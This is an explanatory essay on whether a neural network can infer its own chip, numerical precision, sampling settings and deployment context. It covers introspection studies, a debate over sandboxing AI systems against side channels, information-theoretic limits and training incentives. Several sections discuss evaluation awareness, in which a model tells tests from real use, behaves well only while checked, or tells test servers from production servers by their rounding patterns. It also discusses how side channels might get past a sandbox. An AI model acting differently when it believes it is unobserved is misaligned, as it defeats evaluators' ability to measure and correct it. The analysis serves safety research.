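# What neural networks can infer about their own hardware and deployment

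## What a model would have to know, and how the information could reach it

The same neural network can run on several kinds of computer chip. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, says that the company serves its Claude language models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. The question "Are you running on a GPU or a TPU right now?" therefore has a true answer, which may differ for two people who type the same words to the same model. Whether the model could answer correctly other than by luck is part of the wider question of how much a neural network can find out about its hardware and the setting in which people use it from only its training data, its input and the numbers it computes.

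An ordinary program can ask the operating system what processor it is running on, but a neural network cannot. Its input is a string of tokens, numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The network combines these with its weights, the numbers fixed by training, through layers of multiplication and addition. The output is a raw score, called a logit, for each token that could come next. One run from input to output with fixed weights is a forward pass. Separate software then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts the next pass. A setting called the temperature controls how random the pick is. None of these steps gives the network a reading from the chip. If all machines did perfect arithmetic, the forward pass would give the same logits on every machine for a given input, and the network could not infer which one it had run on.

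Ordinary training also doesn't teach a network to report on its own computation. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) describes models that send each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Such a model cannot accurately say which experts handled a given token, because its training never included the answer. Geiping also finds that models can learn to answer questions like this when researchers train them on the correct answers. So the information was already available to these models, and they lacked only the training to report it. But it isn't obvious that a model receives any information about the type of chip it runs on.

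### What there is to find out

The facts at issue are the chip the model runs on, the numerical precision of its weights, the sampling settings (such as temperature), the batch load (how many other requests the server handles in the same pass), the operator of the service, today's date, and whether the current conversation is a test or real use. The serving stack is the hardware and software that together run a model, from the chip and its drivers up to the numerical libraries, the inference engine and the settings.

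Training data can contain the identity of the company that trained the model, because that is settled before training ends. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) point out in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that temperature is set for the conversation at hand, so no model could report it from training data alone. The same is true of the chip the model runs on, and batch load can change from one forward pass to the next.

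A network's hardware and batch load could leave traces in its computations because of how computers round numbers. Computers hold a network's numbers in floating-point form, which works like scientific notation with a limited number of digits. The processor rounds each sum to fit, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post from Thinking Machines, gives an example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Different chips and libraries may add in different orders and so produce results with different last digits. Batch load has a similar effect, and the post attributes most of the run-to-run variation in language-model services to batch sizes that vary with traffic.

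Quantization is a much coarser change. It means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, to save memory. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so 4-bit quantization rounds each weight to one of them, which slightly changes everything the network computes from that weight.

Grace Kind (2025), in *Architectural Introspection, Hardware Introspection*, includes questions of this sort among the things people mean by introspection in language models. She describes behavioural introspection as the ability to predict one's own outputs, and stateful introspection as the ability to report one's activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and logits. She adds architectural introspection, which covers how many layers a model has and what precision it uses, and hardware introspection, which covers whether it is running on a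 CPU, GPU or TPU and whether the chip is throttling itself because of heat. Some architectural introspection seems attainable to her in theory, but she finds it hard to imagine how a model would acquire hardware introspection, and she recommends thinking about the question "How would it even do that?" Kind files precision under architecture, but an operator can quantize a finished model without changing its design, so precision is treated here as a fact about the serving stack.

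### Four routes

One way to approach Kind's question is to ask how a fact about the serving stack or the deployment could reach the model's computation. There seem to be four paths.

Training text contains a great deal about how companies build and run language models. In a later revision of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann asked GPT-4 how an earthquake in San Francisco could affect it. The model answered that it had no physical presence, but that damage to data centres or network infrastructure could lead to outages and slower responses. The prompt did not mention servers. The answer is sensible for a system of this type, whatever chip it runs on.

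A model does out-of-context reasoning when it draws a conclusion from facts that are in its training data but not in the current prompt. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) defines a sophisticated form of it, in which a training document d influences the model's output M(x) on a prompt x, and seeing how d relates to x takes real understanding. In the paper's running example, one training document states that a company named Latent AI makes the Pangolin chatbot, and another states that Pangolin answers in German. When asked how Latent AI's system would reply to a question about the weather, a model that combines the two facts replies in German. To reason this way about its hardware, a model would need a training document about the chips a certain company uses, plus some hint in the prompt about whose model it is.

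That hint comes by another route, through the current prompt and the results that tools return. An operator can write the date or the model's name into the prompt. Cotra (2023), in *“Situational Awareness” Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, considered this less impressive than an inference from training data, and also mentioned Sydney, the Bing chatbot, which searched the web for information about itself and connected a user to that user's tweets about it. Clues can also appear unintentionally. Cotra observed that convincing a widely deployed model of 2025 that the year is 2023 and that it is still in training would require removing every sign of what its own deployment had changed in the world. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) lists signs of a test that Needham and colleagues had found, such as evaluation-specific terminology and tools for submitting an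 answer. A model with a command line can also run a command that prints the processor's name, but this identifies the machine that ran the command, which may not be the one that computes the model's forward passes.

Numerical effects inside the computation are the route closest to what Kind had in mind. Researchers look for them with a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations to see what these encode. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) fed identical prompts to 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the same models and trained a probe to tell the three apart. At the embedding layer, which was not quantized, the probe did no better than chance (33.3%). Immediately after the first quantized layer, it was right almost every time. Because the prompts were identical, the difference must come from the altered weights and the arithmetic done with them.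 This result alone doesn't show that a probe could tell chips apart, because moving from 16 bits to 4 disturbs a network far more than doing some additions in a different order.

The last route runs through the model's own output. Each token the software picks becomes input to the next forward pass, so anything that affects which tokens are picked can also affect the text the model reads. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to estimate its temperature. In one run at a low setting, it answered "relatively low", citing its consistent and focused replies. To make such an estimate, the model must also have learned from training text what high-temperature writing looks like. These guesses can be unreliable. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, repeated the exercise with four other models and found that when asked for a "crazy"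 sentence, the models nearly always answered "high", whatever the real setting.

### Present, used, reported

A fact is present in a network when it could be recovered from the network's activations. The network uses the fact when changing the signal that carries it would change what the network writes or does. This dependence is called the read-out. The network reports the fact when it states it correctly in words. The evidence is against inferring that a network can report a fact just because the fact is present, though people easily make this inference.

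Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, studied OLMo 3 32B, an open model whose developers published snapshots from every stage of training. They showed it nine numbered sentences, added a disturbance to the activations of one, and asked which sentence had changed. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, a probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model itself answered correctly only 11.1% of the time, which is chance for nine options. In the finished base model, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. A probe on the untrained network, with random weights, scored 37.2%, against 11.3% for a control with shuffled labels, so a signal can spread through a network that has learned nothing. Rubin and colleagues also caution that a successful probe doesn't show that the model relies on the features the probe picks up, even when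 the model answers correctly.

Showing that a model uses a piece of information requires an intervention. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same text in a conversation either as the model's own earlier message or as somebody else's. In 13 of 25 open models, the activations distinguished the model's own message. Only seven of those 13 could identify the message as their own when asked. The team then edited the few directions in the activations that carried this distinction, and the recognition disappeared. The same edits also changed which role several models took in a guessing game where the correct move depended on who had written a message, although nobody asked the models who wrote it. A model can therefore use information without reporting it. Similarly, a network could behave differently on two chips and still answer "I don't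 know" to every question about chips.

### Recalling, inferring and detecting

Suppose a model correctly replies "I run on TPUs." It may have recalled a sentence from its training data, inferred the answer from a cloud provider's name in the prompt, or detected something in its own computation. We can learn almost nothing about which of these happened from one correct answer, because a model that always answers "GPU" will get a perfect score on a GPU cluster.

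*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, rates the evidence on models' awareness of their situation as "conflicted", partly because studies don't distinguish between these things. A model that recognises a public benchmark may just have memorised it.

Geiping separates detection from the rest by requiring that natural changes in the internal state change the report even when the visible text stays the same. For the chip, that means holding the prompt fixed, moving the model to other hardware, and checking whether the answer changes to match. Song and colleagues give the example of an experimenter who takes a sleeper's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake. The sleeper can then correctly say whether they have a fever, but we wouldn't call that introspection. They therefore reserve the word for a process more reliable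 than anything a third party could do with the same amount of computation or less. The models' guesses about their sampling temperature fail this test, since they judged their own setting no better than another model's. Comșa and Shanahan accept any causal link between the internal state and an accurate report as introspection. For hardware, the stricter definition seems more useful because it picks out what we could learn from the model's report that we couldn't already infer from its text.

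A network might detect that its activations differ between two machines and still be unable to connect one machine's rounding pattern with the word "TPU", unless something in training had linked them.

### Knowing about models and knowing that one is a model

Berglund and colleagues borrow a story from philosophy in which Brad Pitt wakes with total amnesia and reads about the actor Brad Pitt in a newspaper. If the article mentions that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine, he won't look for it until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. He lacks self-locating knowledge, the knowledge of which person in the story he is. A language model could likewise hold detailed and correct beliefs about how companies test and serve language models without applying any of them to itself.

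This is the third part of their definition of situational awareness. A model M is situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like M, if it can recognise which of these stages it is in (where the stages differ enough to allow it), and if this knowledge is self-locating. In their formal version, M knows a proposition if it answers "Yes" to every phrasing of the question whether that proposition is true. They formalise self-location as a condition on behaviour: if M knows that the output ŷ maximises its reward R(y|x) for the input x, then M(x) = ŷ. They claim only that a formalisation can be written down, not that this one is especially good.

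Other definitions differ in what they cover. Ngo and colleagues, following Cotra, define the term as the skill of identifying which abstract knowledge is relevant to the system itself and its context, and applying that knowledge when choosing actions. Their examples include the fact that the system is "implemented on physical hardware". *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) has five levels, none of which includes hardware. They start with a system's ability to identify itself as an AI, followed by its ability to tell evaluation from deployment, and end with prediction of its own behaviour. Berglund and colleagues expect larger models to form an ever more detailed picture of earlier language models, including "the hardware they run on", but this is knowledge about models in general. A model needs one of the other three routes to learn about the particular chip it is running on now.

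### Why evaluators and operators care

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. The practical worry is that a model with this ability could behave well only while someone is checking. Cotra gave an example of how this could make a safety measurement ambiguous. Suppose that larger models need fewer training examples to pass a safety test. The same trend could appear because large models are naturally inclined to be safe, or because they are quicker to work out what the evaluators want and would behave differently once nobody could correct them.

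Izawa and colleagues extend the concern to the serving stack. A model that recognised its own computational state could make its behaviour depend on that state, and benchmark results would then lose their value. Evaluators can rewrite a prompt until it looks like real use, but if the test servers ran at a different precision from the production servers, rewriting would not remove the numerical trace of that difference.

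Operators also want customers to get the same model whichever chip serves them. Anthropic says it holds its implementations on the three hardware platforms to "strict equivalence standards" (quoted in InfoQ, 2025). The closer an operator comes to meeting such a standard, the less there is for a model to detect. But in the summer of 2025, a latent bug in the compiler for Google's TPUs affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

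## How much any observer could infer: limits from information theory

An ideal observer is a reasoner that draws every conclusion its observations support. No real network comes close to this, but an ideal observer sets an upper limit on what a network can infer. If an ideal observer could not work out the chip type from everything a network receives and computes, the network can't either.

In *Side-channels*, a short 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher davidad (David A. Dalrymple) made a simple argument that the numerical route yields nothing at all. A side channel is a way of learning about a program or its data by means other than the expected inputs and outputs, as UW PLSE's *Assembly transformations against side channels* (2024) explains. People usually worry that an outsider will use one to steal a password or a cryptographic key. davidad instead asked whether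 something inside a computation could learn about the world outside it.

### The determinism argument

davidad wanted to keep an AI built for one task from learning about human psychology, virology or biochemistry. He proposed two precautions. One is to train only on inputs that would be just as likely in a universe with different physics and different builders, such as games of Go that the system plays against itself. The other is to run the system in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with error-correcting memory and no clock, network access or source of randomness. He thought that neither happens by default.

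The argument for the sandbox starts from the fact that a mathematical function has the same output for the same input wherever anyone evaluates it. A network with fixed weights is such a function, provided the software adds no randomness. Any two machines that compute it correctly therefore produce identical numbers, and nobody can tell from the numbers which machine produced them. Only the input can carry information about the outside world. davidad allowed one possible exception, that the computation shows somebody has enough computing power to run it. He wasn't sure even of this, because a clever optimiser might have found a shortcut.

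Let x be the input and f_h(x) be all the numbers that machine h computes from it. If f_h(x) is the same for every h, then seeing it reveals nothing about h. This argument is valid, so any disagreement has to be about the premise that f_h(x) is the same for every h.

Programmers usually call a computation deterministic when a machine gets the same result every time it repeats the work. davidad's conclusion requires a stronger premise, that different machines also get the same result as each other. Suppose one chip always adds a list from left to right and another always adds it in pairs. Both are deterministic and neither makes a mistake, but their results can differ in the last digits because of rounding. Removing clocks and randomness does not eliminate this difference, and may make it easier to detect because there is less noise to hide it.

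### Objections to the argument

One commenter under the post illustrated the point about addition with a program that sums a list by giving each of eight processor cores an eighth of it and then combining the eight partial sums. The rounding errors in the total reflect how the list was split, even though the program is deterministic. davidad replied about number formats but did not address the order of the additions.

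How much the order of addition reveals depends on what determines it. NVIDIA's GPUs multiply small blocks of matrices in units called tensor cores. Within a single tensor-core operation, the hardware fixes the order and software cannot change it, according to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026). Above that level, software chooses the order, often by fixed rules that depend on the array sizes, number format and library version. These orders are stable features of a serving stack. Some programs instead let parallel threads add their results in whatever order they finish. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) treats this as randomly shuffling the numbers before adding them. An order that varies this way mostly gives an observer noise.

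Researchers can reconstruct the hardware's fixed addition orders from its results alone. *Hawkeye* (2026) chooses inputs so that a subset of 16 products cancels to zero. If the subset then has no effect on the final bits, the hardware must be adding it as a separate group. Trying every subset reveals how the groups nest. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) uses an automatic theorem prover to find revealing inputs, and shows that tensor cores keep three extra carry bits when they add five terms. A network can't choose its inputs this carefully, but an ideal observer could still learn something from ordinary ones.

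The objection about rounding therefore succeeds against the sandbox as davidad described it. He could respond by asking for stricter arithmetic, and he did claim that deterministic machine learning is "eminently doable" without a noticeable loss of speed. *CertiSum* (2026) distinguishes several degrees of strictness. Adding numbers in a repeatable order is enough to give one setup the same result on every run. If the order also stays the same however the work is divided, the result doesn't depend on the number of processors. But two implementations that fix different orders can still produce different results. Exact accumulation prevents this by summing in a register wide enough that no rounding happens until the end. Every order then gives the same answer, as long as the terms and the final rounding rule are the same. If every operation in a network met this standard on every machine, davidad's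 premise would be true, and the network could not use numerical differences to infer its hardware.

The commenter who gave the eight-core example also argued that floating-point precision shows whether a system is built on 32 or 64 bits. davidad answered that binary floating point is a natural choice that other civilisations would probably also make. A commenter objected that many details of the usual standard are less natural, such as subnormals (a way of writing numbers very close to zero). davidad guessed that at least 10% of alien computers would have subnormals. He thought designers should filter out the spare bits in NaNs (the codes for undefined results), because vendors handle these differently. A commenter replied that every design decision, including how many digits to keep, how large exponents can get and whether to have a minus zero, reveals a few more bits of information.

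An event with probability 10% carries −log₂ 0.1 ≈ 3.3 bits, so on davidad's guess, subnormals could give an observer up to 3.3 bits about which kind of civilisation built its computer. The commenter is right that such details add up, but they matter much less to an observer who already knows it is on Earth and wants to know which chip it has. *Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations* (2013) notes that the IEEE 754 standard specifies number formats completely. An observer therefore can't use the format to distinguish two chips that share it. The format is informative only when operators run the model at different precisions on different machines.

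Memory errors are a different problem because they mean the machine has not computed the function correctly. Cosmic rays and heat can flip bits, and a commenter pointed out that software can already observe such flips. davidad cited a range of 0.2 to 20 memory faults per billion device-hours and put the training of GPT-3 at 1 to 3 million device-hours, which gives 0.0002 to 0.06 expected faults for the whole run. A run a thousand times larger would have 0.2 to 60 expected faults, so his claim that there would probably be none doesn't hold at every scale. His other reply, that the flips are close to random and no algorithm can amplify them into facts about life on Earth, seems better. To detect a flip, a network would also need some way to determine what the uncorrupted number should have been.

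The hardest objection to rule out in general is that a program might improvise a clock. In *All of β-redex's Comments + Replies*, β-redex doubted that davidad's list of precautions was complete, given how much information modern processors leak. One example discussed was Spectre, an attack in which sandboxed code, such as the script on a web page, infers private data from side effects of the processor's predictions about what to compute next. davidad replied that such attacks need access to something nondeterministic, such as a timer or shared memory, and that a sandbox can block that access. He noted that blockchain contracts already run deterministically. A commenter then suggested rowhammer, an effect in which repeated writes to one part of a memory chip flip bits in a neighbouring part. A program could put an instruction between the writes and estimate its duration from the number of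 writes needed for a flip. The commenter didn't claim that this would work, only that nobody had ruled out something similar.

This seems a fair reason for doubt about arbitrary programs, but a much weaker one for neural networks. The software almost entirely fixes which arrays the chip reads and writes, and the network's input mainly changes the values in them, so the network cannot make the chip write to the same address a million times. A model that can run its own code has more control over memory access, but it can usually get the time directly from the system.

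### How many bits, and how many mistakes

If machines do differ numerically, information theory gives a limit on how accurately an observer could identify the chip type from a given amount of evidence. Let V be the chip type, Y everything the observer sees, and V̂ the observer's guess. The mutual information I(V; Y) is the average number of bits that Y reveals about V. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) presents two results that express the limit in terms of I(V; Y).

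The first is the data-processing inequality. If the guess depends on the chip only through Y, then

I(V; V̂) ≤ I(V; Y).

In words, thinking about the evidence cannot add information that was not in the evidence.

The inequality applies to a network when Y includes every number the network computes before it answers, plus anything in its input that bears on the chip. The network itself runs on the chip, so each layer's arithmetic adds new rounding errors. If Y included only the activations at layer 10, the final answer could contain more information about the chip than Y does.

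Fano's inequality relates information to mistakes. Suppose someone has heard the guess and wants to settle what V really is. They can first ask whether the guess is right and, if it isn't, ask which of the other M − 1 possibilities is true. Counting the uncertainty in these two questions gives

H(V | V̂) ≤ H₂(P) + P log₂(M − 1).

Here H(V | V̂) is the uncertainty about V that remains after the guess, P is the probability that the guess is wrong, and H₂(P) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes-or-no event with probability P. When all M possibilities are equally likely at the start, a slightly weaker version is easier to use:

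P ≥ 1 − (I(V; V̂) + 1) / log₂ M.

Identifying one of eight equally likely chip types requires log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the numerical signal carries 1 bit of information about the chip type, the simplified form of Fano's inequality gives an error probability of P ≥ 1 − (1 + 1)/3 = 1/3, so even an ideal observer will name the wrong chip at least a third of the time. The full inequality raises this minimum to about 37%.

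Fano's inequality gives 37% as a lower bound on the error rate, but whether an observer can reach it depends on what information the bit provides. A signal that identifies the correct chip 63% of the time and otherwise indicates one of the other seven at random carries 1 bit, and an observer who relies on it is wrong 37% of the time. A signal that reliably shows which of two groups of four contains the chip also carries 1 bit, but the observer still has to guess among four chips and is wrong 75% of the time. With no signal, the error rate would be 87.5%.

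When there are only two candidates, such as a GPU and a TPU, the simplified formula gives a negative number and is useless. Scarlett and Cevher recommend using the full version instead, which becomes I(V; V̂) ≥ 1 − H₂(P). With a tenth of a bit of information, the error rate can't be lower than about 32%, compared with 50% for random guessing, so even a little information could give a model a real advantage.

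### Adding up weak evidence

A weak signal can become a strong one if the observer sees it often enough. Suppose the observer is comparing two chips, A and B. Each observation y is evidence for A to the extent that A makes it more likely than B does, and Bayes' rule measures this by the ratio P_A(y)/P_B(y). Multiplying the odds by this ratio updates them. With logarithms the multiplication becomes addition:

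log(odds after) = log(odds before) + the sum of log(P_A(y)/P_B(y)) over all observations.

If the chip is A, the average value of each term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

If each observation provides 0.01 nats of evidence on average, an observer who starts at even odds needs about 460 observations to reach odds of 99 to 1 (ln 99 ≈ 4.6 nats, and 4.6/0.01 = 460).

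This is an average. If the evidence consists of many small independent contributions, the total after 460 observations has a mean of 4.6 nats and a standard deviation of about 3. Roughly half the time, the observer has not reached odds of 99 to 1, and about one time in fifteen the evidence favours the wrong chip.

Repetition also helps only if the observations are new. On a fully deterministic machine, running the same prompt 460 times produces the same numbers each time, so every run after the first adds no information. The observer needs different sums with different rounding errors. A single forward pass contains enough sums that it could in principle supply 460 useful observations, although many would be correlated and would count for less. The observer also needs somewhere to keep the running total. An ideal observer has this by definition, but ordinary training gives a network little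 reason to develop it.

If two chips always round a particular sum differently, an observer who knows both results needs only one example of that sum to tell the chips apart.

### Separating machines and naming them

We have assumed so far that the observer knows in advance what each chip's numbers look like. Without that knowledge, the observer can at best sort machines into groups.

Serving stacks whose arithmetic gives bit-identical results form an equivalence class, and no amount of numerical evidence can distinguish its members. Scarlett and Cevher give a version of Fano's inequality for cases where finding the right neighbourhood is enough. If each neighbourhood contains N of the M possibilities, log₂ M in the formula becomes log₂(M/N). If eight chip types fall into two such classes of four, the observer needs only 1 bit to find the right class.

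Even if every chip has its own pattern, an observer needs other information to learn a chip's name. Suppose an observer can perfectly recognise eight patterns but doesn't know which name goes with which pattern. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to match eight names to eight patterns. If the observer considers them all equally likely, seeing the third pattern leaves every name with a probability of 1/8, as before. The pattern carries 3 bits about which machine is running but none about its name. Matching all the names to patterns would take log₂ 40,320 ≈ 15.3 bits, which must come from outside the patterns.

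Such a link can come from training on labelled examples, in which the network runs on a known chip and learns the correct answer. Seven labels would be enough, since the eighth follows by elimination. The link can also come from a description. An ideal observer that had read how a particular tensor core groups its additions could calculate the last digits this grouping would produce and compare them with its own. Papers like *Hawkeye* and *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* contain such descriptions, and a language model may well have them in its training data. To use them, however, the model would have to predict rounding errors from the text and check them against its own activations.

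In some cases, a model may only need to sort servers into groups. To behave differently on test servers and production servers, it would need to tell the two apart and to have learned which behaviour went with which pattern, but it wouldn't need to know what kind of chip either used.

### How far a few observations can go

An older dispute is about whether a sufficiently intelligent observer could get around limits like these by making better use of its data. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a civilisation of unusually clever humans who see the stars flicker in a pattern, one bit per second. The first message is a grid of about 4.2 million bits. From it and a few later grids, their physicists work out that these are flat pictures of a five-dimensional world and infer much of its physics.

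Yudkowsky argued that people underestimate how much can be inferred from a small amount of data. He claimed that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He thought it might even guess the theory from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass. He accepted that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit reveals nothing about a quantity it is uncorrelated with across the worlds the observer thinks possible. But he held that these limits are far above anything humans achieve.

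His standard of comparison was Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. A hypothesis that takes K bits to write down starts with a weight of roughly 2^−K. A commenter in a later discussion recalled Yudkowsky's estimate that the laws of physics take only about 500 bits. An image can contain millions of bits, which might seem more than enough evidence to find them.

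titotal, a computational physicist, disagreed in 2023 in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* He argued that most of those bits are about the wrong things. A 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on contains little more information than a bad one. By his estimate, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, ten billion times as much. A webcam shows things accelerating downwards, but it doesn't show that masses attract each other. The camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. titotal then revealed that the apple and the grass in his own example images were computer graphics. The software behind them contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's,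 so nobody could have deduced from them that either theory was true of the world that produced them.

Some replies to titotal were about what should count as simple. One commenter noted that general relativity very closely approximates Newton's law for everyday objects, so seeing an apple obey that law is no evidence for Newton over Einstein. titotal was treating Newton's theory as the default, and thought this was justified because the theory takes fewer symbols to write and is easier to simulate. The commenter replied that ease of simulation is different from simplicity, since a short equation can be very hard to solve. titotal later conceded that general relativity might count as the simpler theory to someone who already knew all the physics Einstein knew, but not to an observer with three pictures.

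Others pointed to the length of the whole hypothesis. To explain its own pixels, the observer needs bridge rules, which connect the laws of physics to what it sees. These rules have to specify that there is a camera on a planet with apples, and they may take many more bits than the laws themselves. The hypothesis that the world is just a table listing these pixels in this order would fit the data perfectly, and only a prior that penalises long tables counts against it.

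Mutual information, I(V; Y), cannot settle a dispute like this because it depends on the prior. Bayes' rule is more helpful. The odds after an observation are the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. A webcam cannot measure any difference between Newton's and Einstein's predictions for an apple, so the multiplier is almost exactly 1, and three frames barely change the odds between general relativity and Newton's theory. titotal is right that the apple doesn't provide the evidence. Yudkowsky's literal claim, that the theory would be under consideration, can still be true, but only if the prior already made the theory probable enough to consider.

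The same holds for chips. Suppose that 90% of the servers running a certain model use GPUs and 10% use TPUs, and that the model has learned this from its training text. It can answer "GPU" every time and be right 90% of the time without detecting anything. If it is on a TPU, it starts with odds of 9 to 1 against the TPU. At 0.01 nats per observation, it needs about 220 observations to reach even odds and about 680 to reach 99 to 1 in favour of the TPU. If the two chips give bit-identical results, more observations won't change the odds.

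A good prior also reduces the evidence needed, because it shortens the list of candidates. Yudkowsky's observer has to find its world among all computable ones, whereas a language model trained on text about the computing industry may have only a handful of chips to consider. This is why davidad's two precautions work separately. Exact arithmetic on every machine would prevent a network from detecting its chip, but a model trained on web text could still make an informed guess. davidad listed CommonCrawl, a large collection of web pages, among the datasets that fail his test for careful inputs.

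## Which of those inferences training builds into a network

Training pushes a network only towards inferences that improve its score, whereas an ideal observer uses all the evidence it has. A language model's training starts with pretraining, in which the network processes a passage of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its penalty, called the log loss, is −log q, where q is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Pretraining therefore encourages a network to infer its hardware only if knowing the hardware would reduce the log loss.

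### What knowing the hardware is worth

Let X be the text so far, Y the next token and V the serving stack. A predictor that sees only X and gives probabilities q(Y|X) has an average loss of

H(Y|X) + E[D(p‖q)] ≥ H(Y|X).

Here p stands for the true probabilities, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The best achievable loss is therefore H(Y|X). For a predictor that also sees V it is H(Y|X, V), so knowing V lowers the best achievable loss by

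H(Y|X) − H(Y|X, V) = I(Y; V|X).

The right-hand side is the average number of bits that V reveals about Y to someone who already knows X. The identity is textbook information theory, but what follows about hardware is our own unpublished reasoning from it.

If the serving stack never varies during training, V provides no information and the saving is zero. For example, training a model on only one kind of chip does not reward it for telling chips apart.

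The saving is also zero if the chip makes no difference to the next token. Suppose a developer trains a model on a mixture of GPUs and TPUs. A sentence from a nineteenth-century novel continues the same way whichever chip processes it, so knowing the chip doesn't help the model predict the next word. This is true of nearly all pretraining text, including text about chips. The text of a web page that mentions TPUs may depend on the machine its author used, but not on the machine now training a network on it.

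When a language model wrote some of the training text, pretraining can reward a network for inferring that model's settings rather than its own. Text sampled at a high temperature is more erratic, so the network can predict it better if it works out that the temperature was high. When the network later continues its own text, it is the writer, so it can use the same skill to infer its own settings. This would explain why the models that Song and colleagues tested judged their own temperature no better than another model's.

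If a developer carelessly sent all the computer code to GPUs and all the prose to TPUs, knowing the chip would help a network predict the first few tokens of each document. But the total reduction in loss over a document can't exceed the information in V. With eight equally likely serving stacks, this is 3 bits, or 0.003 bits per token in a document of 1,000 tokens.

### When training does reward it

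The identity compares the best possible predictors, and real networks fall short of these partly because of rounding. On machine v, rounding errors change the logits slightly, so the network gives probabilities q_v and has an average loss of H(Y|X) + E[D(p‖q_v)]. The second term depends on the machine, and a network could in principle reduce it by detecting the machine and correcting for its errors.

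For ordinary chips, the gain would be tiny. If the network's probabilities are otherwise right, small errors in the logits increase the loss by about half their variance, so errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 add roughly 0.00005 nats per token. If all the training happens on one kind of chip, the weights can also compensate for its errors without the network having to tell chips apart. The gain is much larger for networks that engineers train directly on imprecise physical devices.

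Reinforcement learning is a more important exception, because the reward for a model's actions may depend on the machine. Suppose a coding agent can give a quick answer that is right 60% of the time, or think for longer and be right 80% of the time. On slow servers, the longer attempt always times out and fails. If half the servers are slow, an agent that can't tell which kind it has does best by always answering quickly, which scores 60%. An agent that can tell scores 70% by thinking longer only on the fast servers.

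Training like this would reward the agent for finding out how fast its server is. It probably wouldn't teach the agent to recognise rounding patterns, because the times printed in a tool's output are much easier to use. Rewards that depend on tools also encourage the agent to find out about hardware. For example, if a program has to run on a certain processor, the agent benefits from looking up the processor's name, even if the network itself runs elsewhere.

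Developers can also create the incentive on purpose by training a model to answer "Which chip are you running on?" with the correct name. With eight equally likely chips and no clue in the prompt, knowing the chip reduces the loss on the name token by 3 bits. Geiping's result on experts came from the same kind of training. The identity shows only that the knowledge would be useful, and the network still needs a numerical signal that differs between chips.

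### Inference within a prompt

Pretraining rewards a network for inferring the hidden causes of a text. Much of the theory about how networks do this concerns in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish" as the next word.

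Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suggested that this ability comes from learning to predict coherent documents. A short biography tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict it well, a model has to infer that it is a biography. They call this hidden theme a concept, and write the model's prediction as an average over concepts:

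p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

As the examples accumulate, p(concept | prompt) concentrates on the concept that they share.

To prove this, Xie and colleagues assumed that each document is generated by a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits tokens. The concept sets the probabilities of the moves. They also assumed that the network had learned the pretraining distribution perfectly. Prompts are unusual text under this distribution because they jump abruptly from one example to the next, which makes the concept harder to infer. The proof requires each example to provide more evidence for the true concept over every rival, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, than the jumps can cancel. The network's predictions then become optimal as the number of examples grows, because the evidence adds up, as it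 also does when the rivals are two chips.

They also trained networks on artificial documents generated from five concepts. With a vocabulary of 50 symbols and 64 ten-token examples in the prompt, a four-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models) was right 60% of the time, and a 16-layer one was right 85% of the time. An LSTM, an older design that processes tokens one at a time, reached 96%. When the training documents all came from a single concept, extra examples in the prompt didn't help. In-context learning also failed when the prompt came from a concept absent from training. If hardware works like a concept in this respect, a network that has only ever run on one kind of chip won't have learned to infer which kind it is on.

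*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports a related bound from later theory. When a text may come from any of N sources, the error within the prompt is at most log(N)/τ after τ tokens. The limit of 3 bits per document for eight serving stacks has the same form. When there are few possible sources, a good predictor soon loses very little by not knowing the source at the start.

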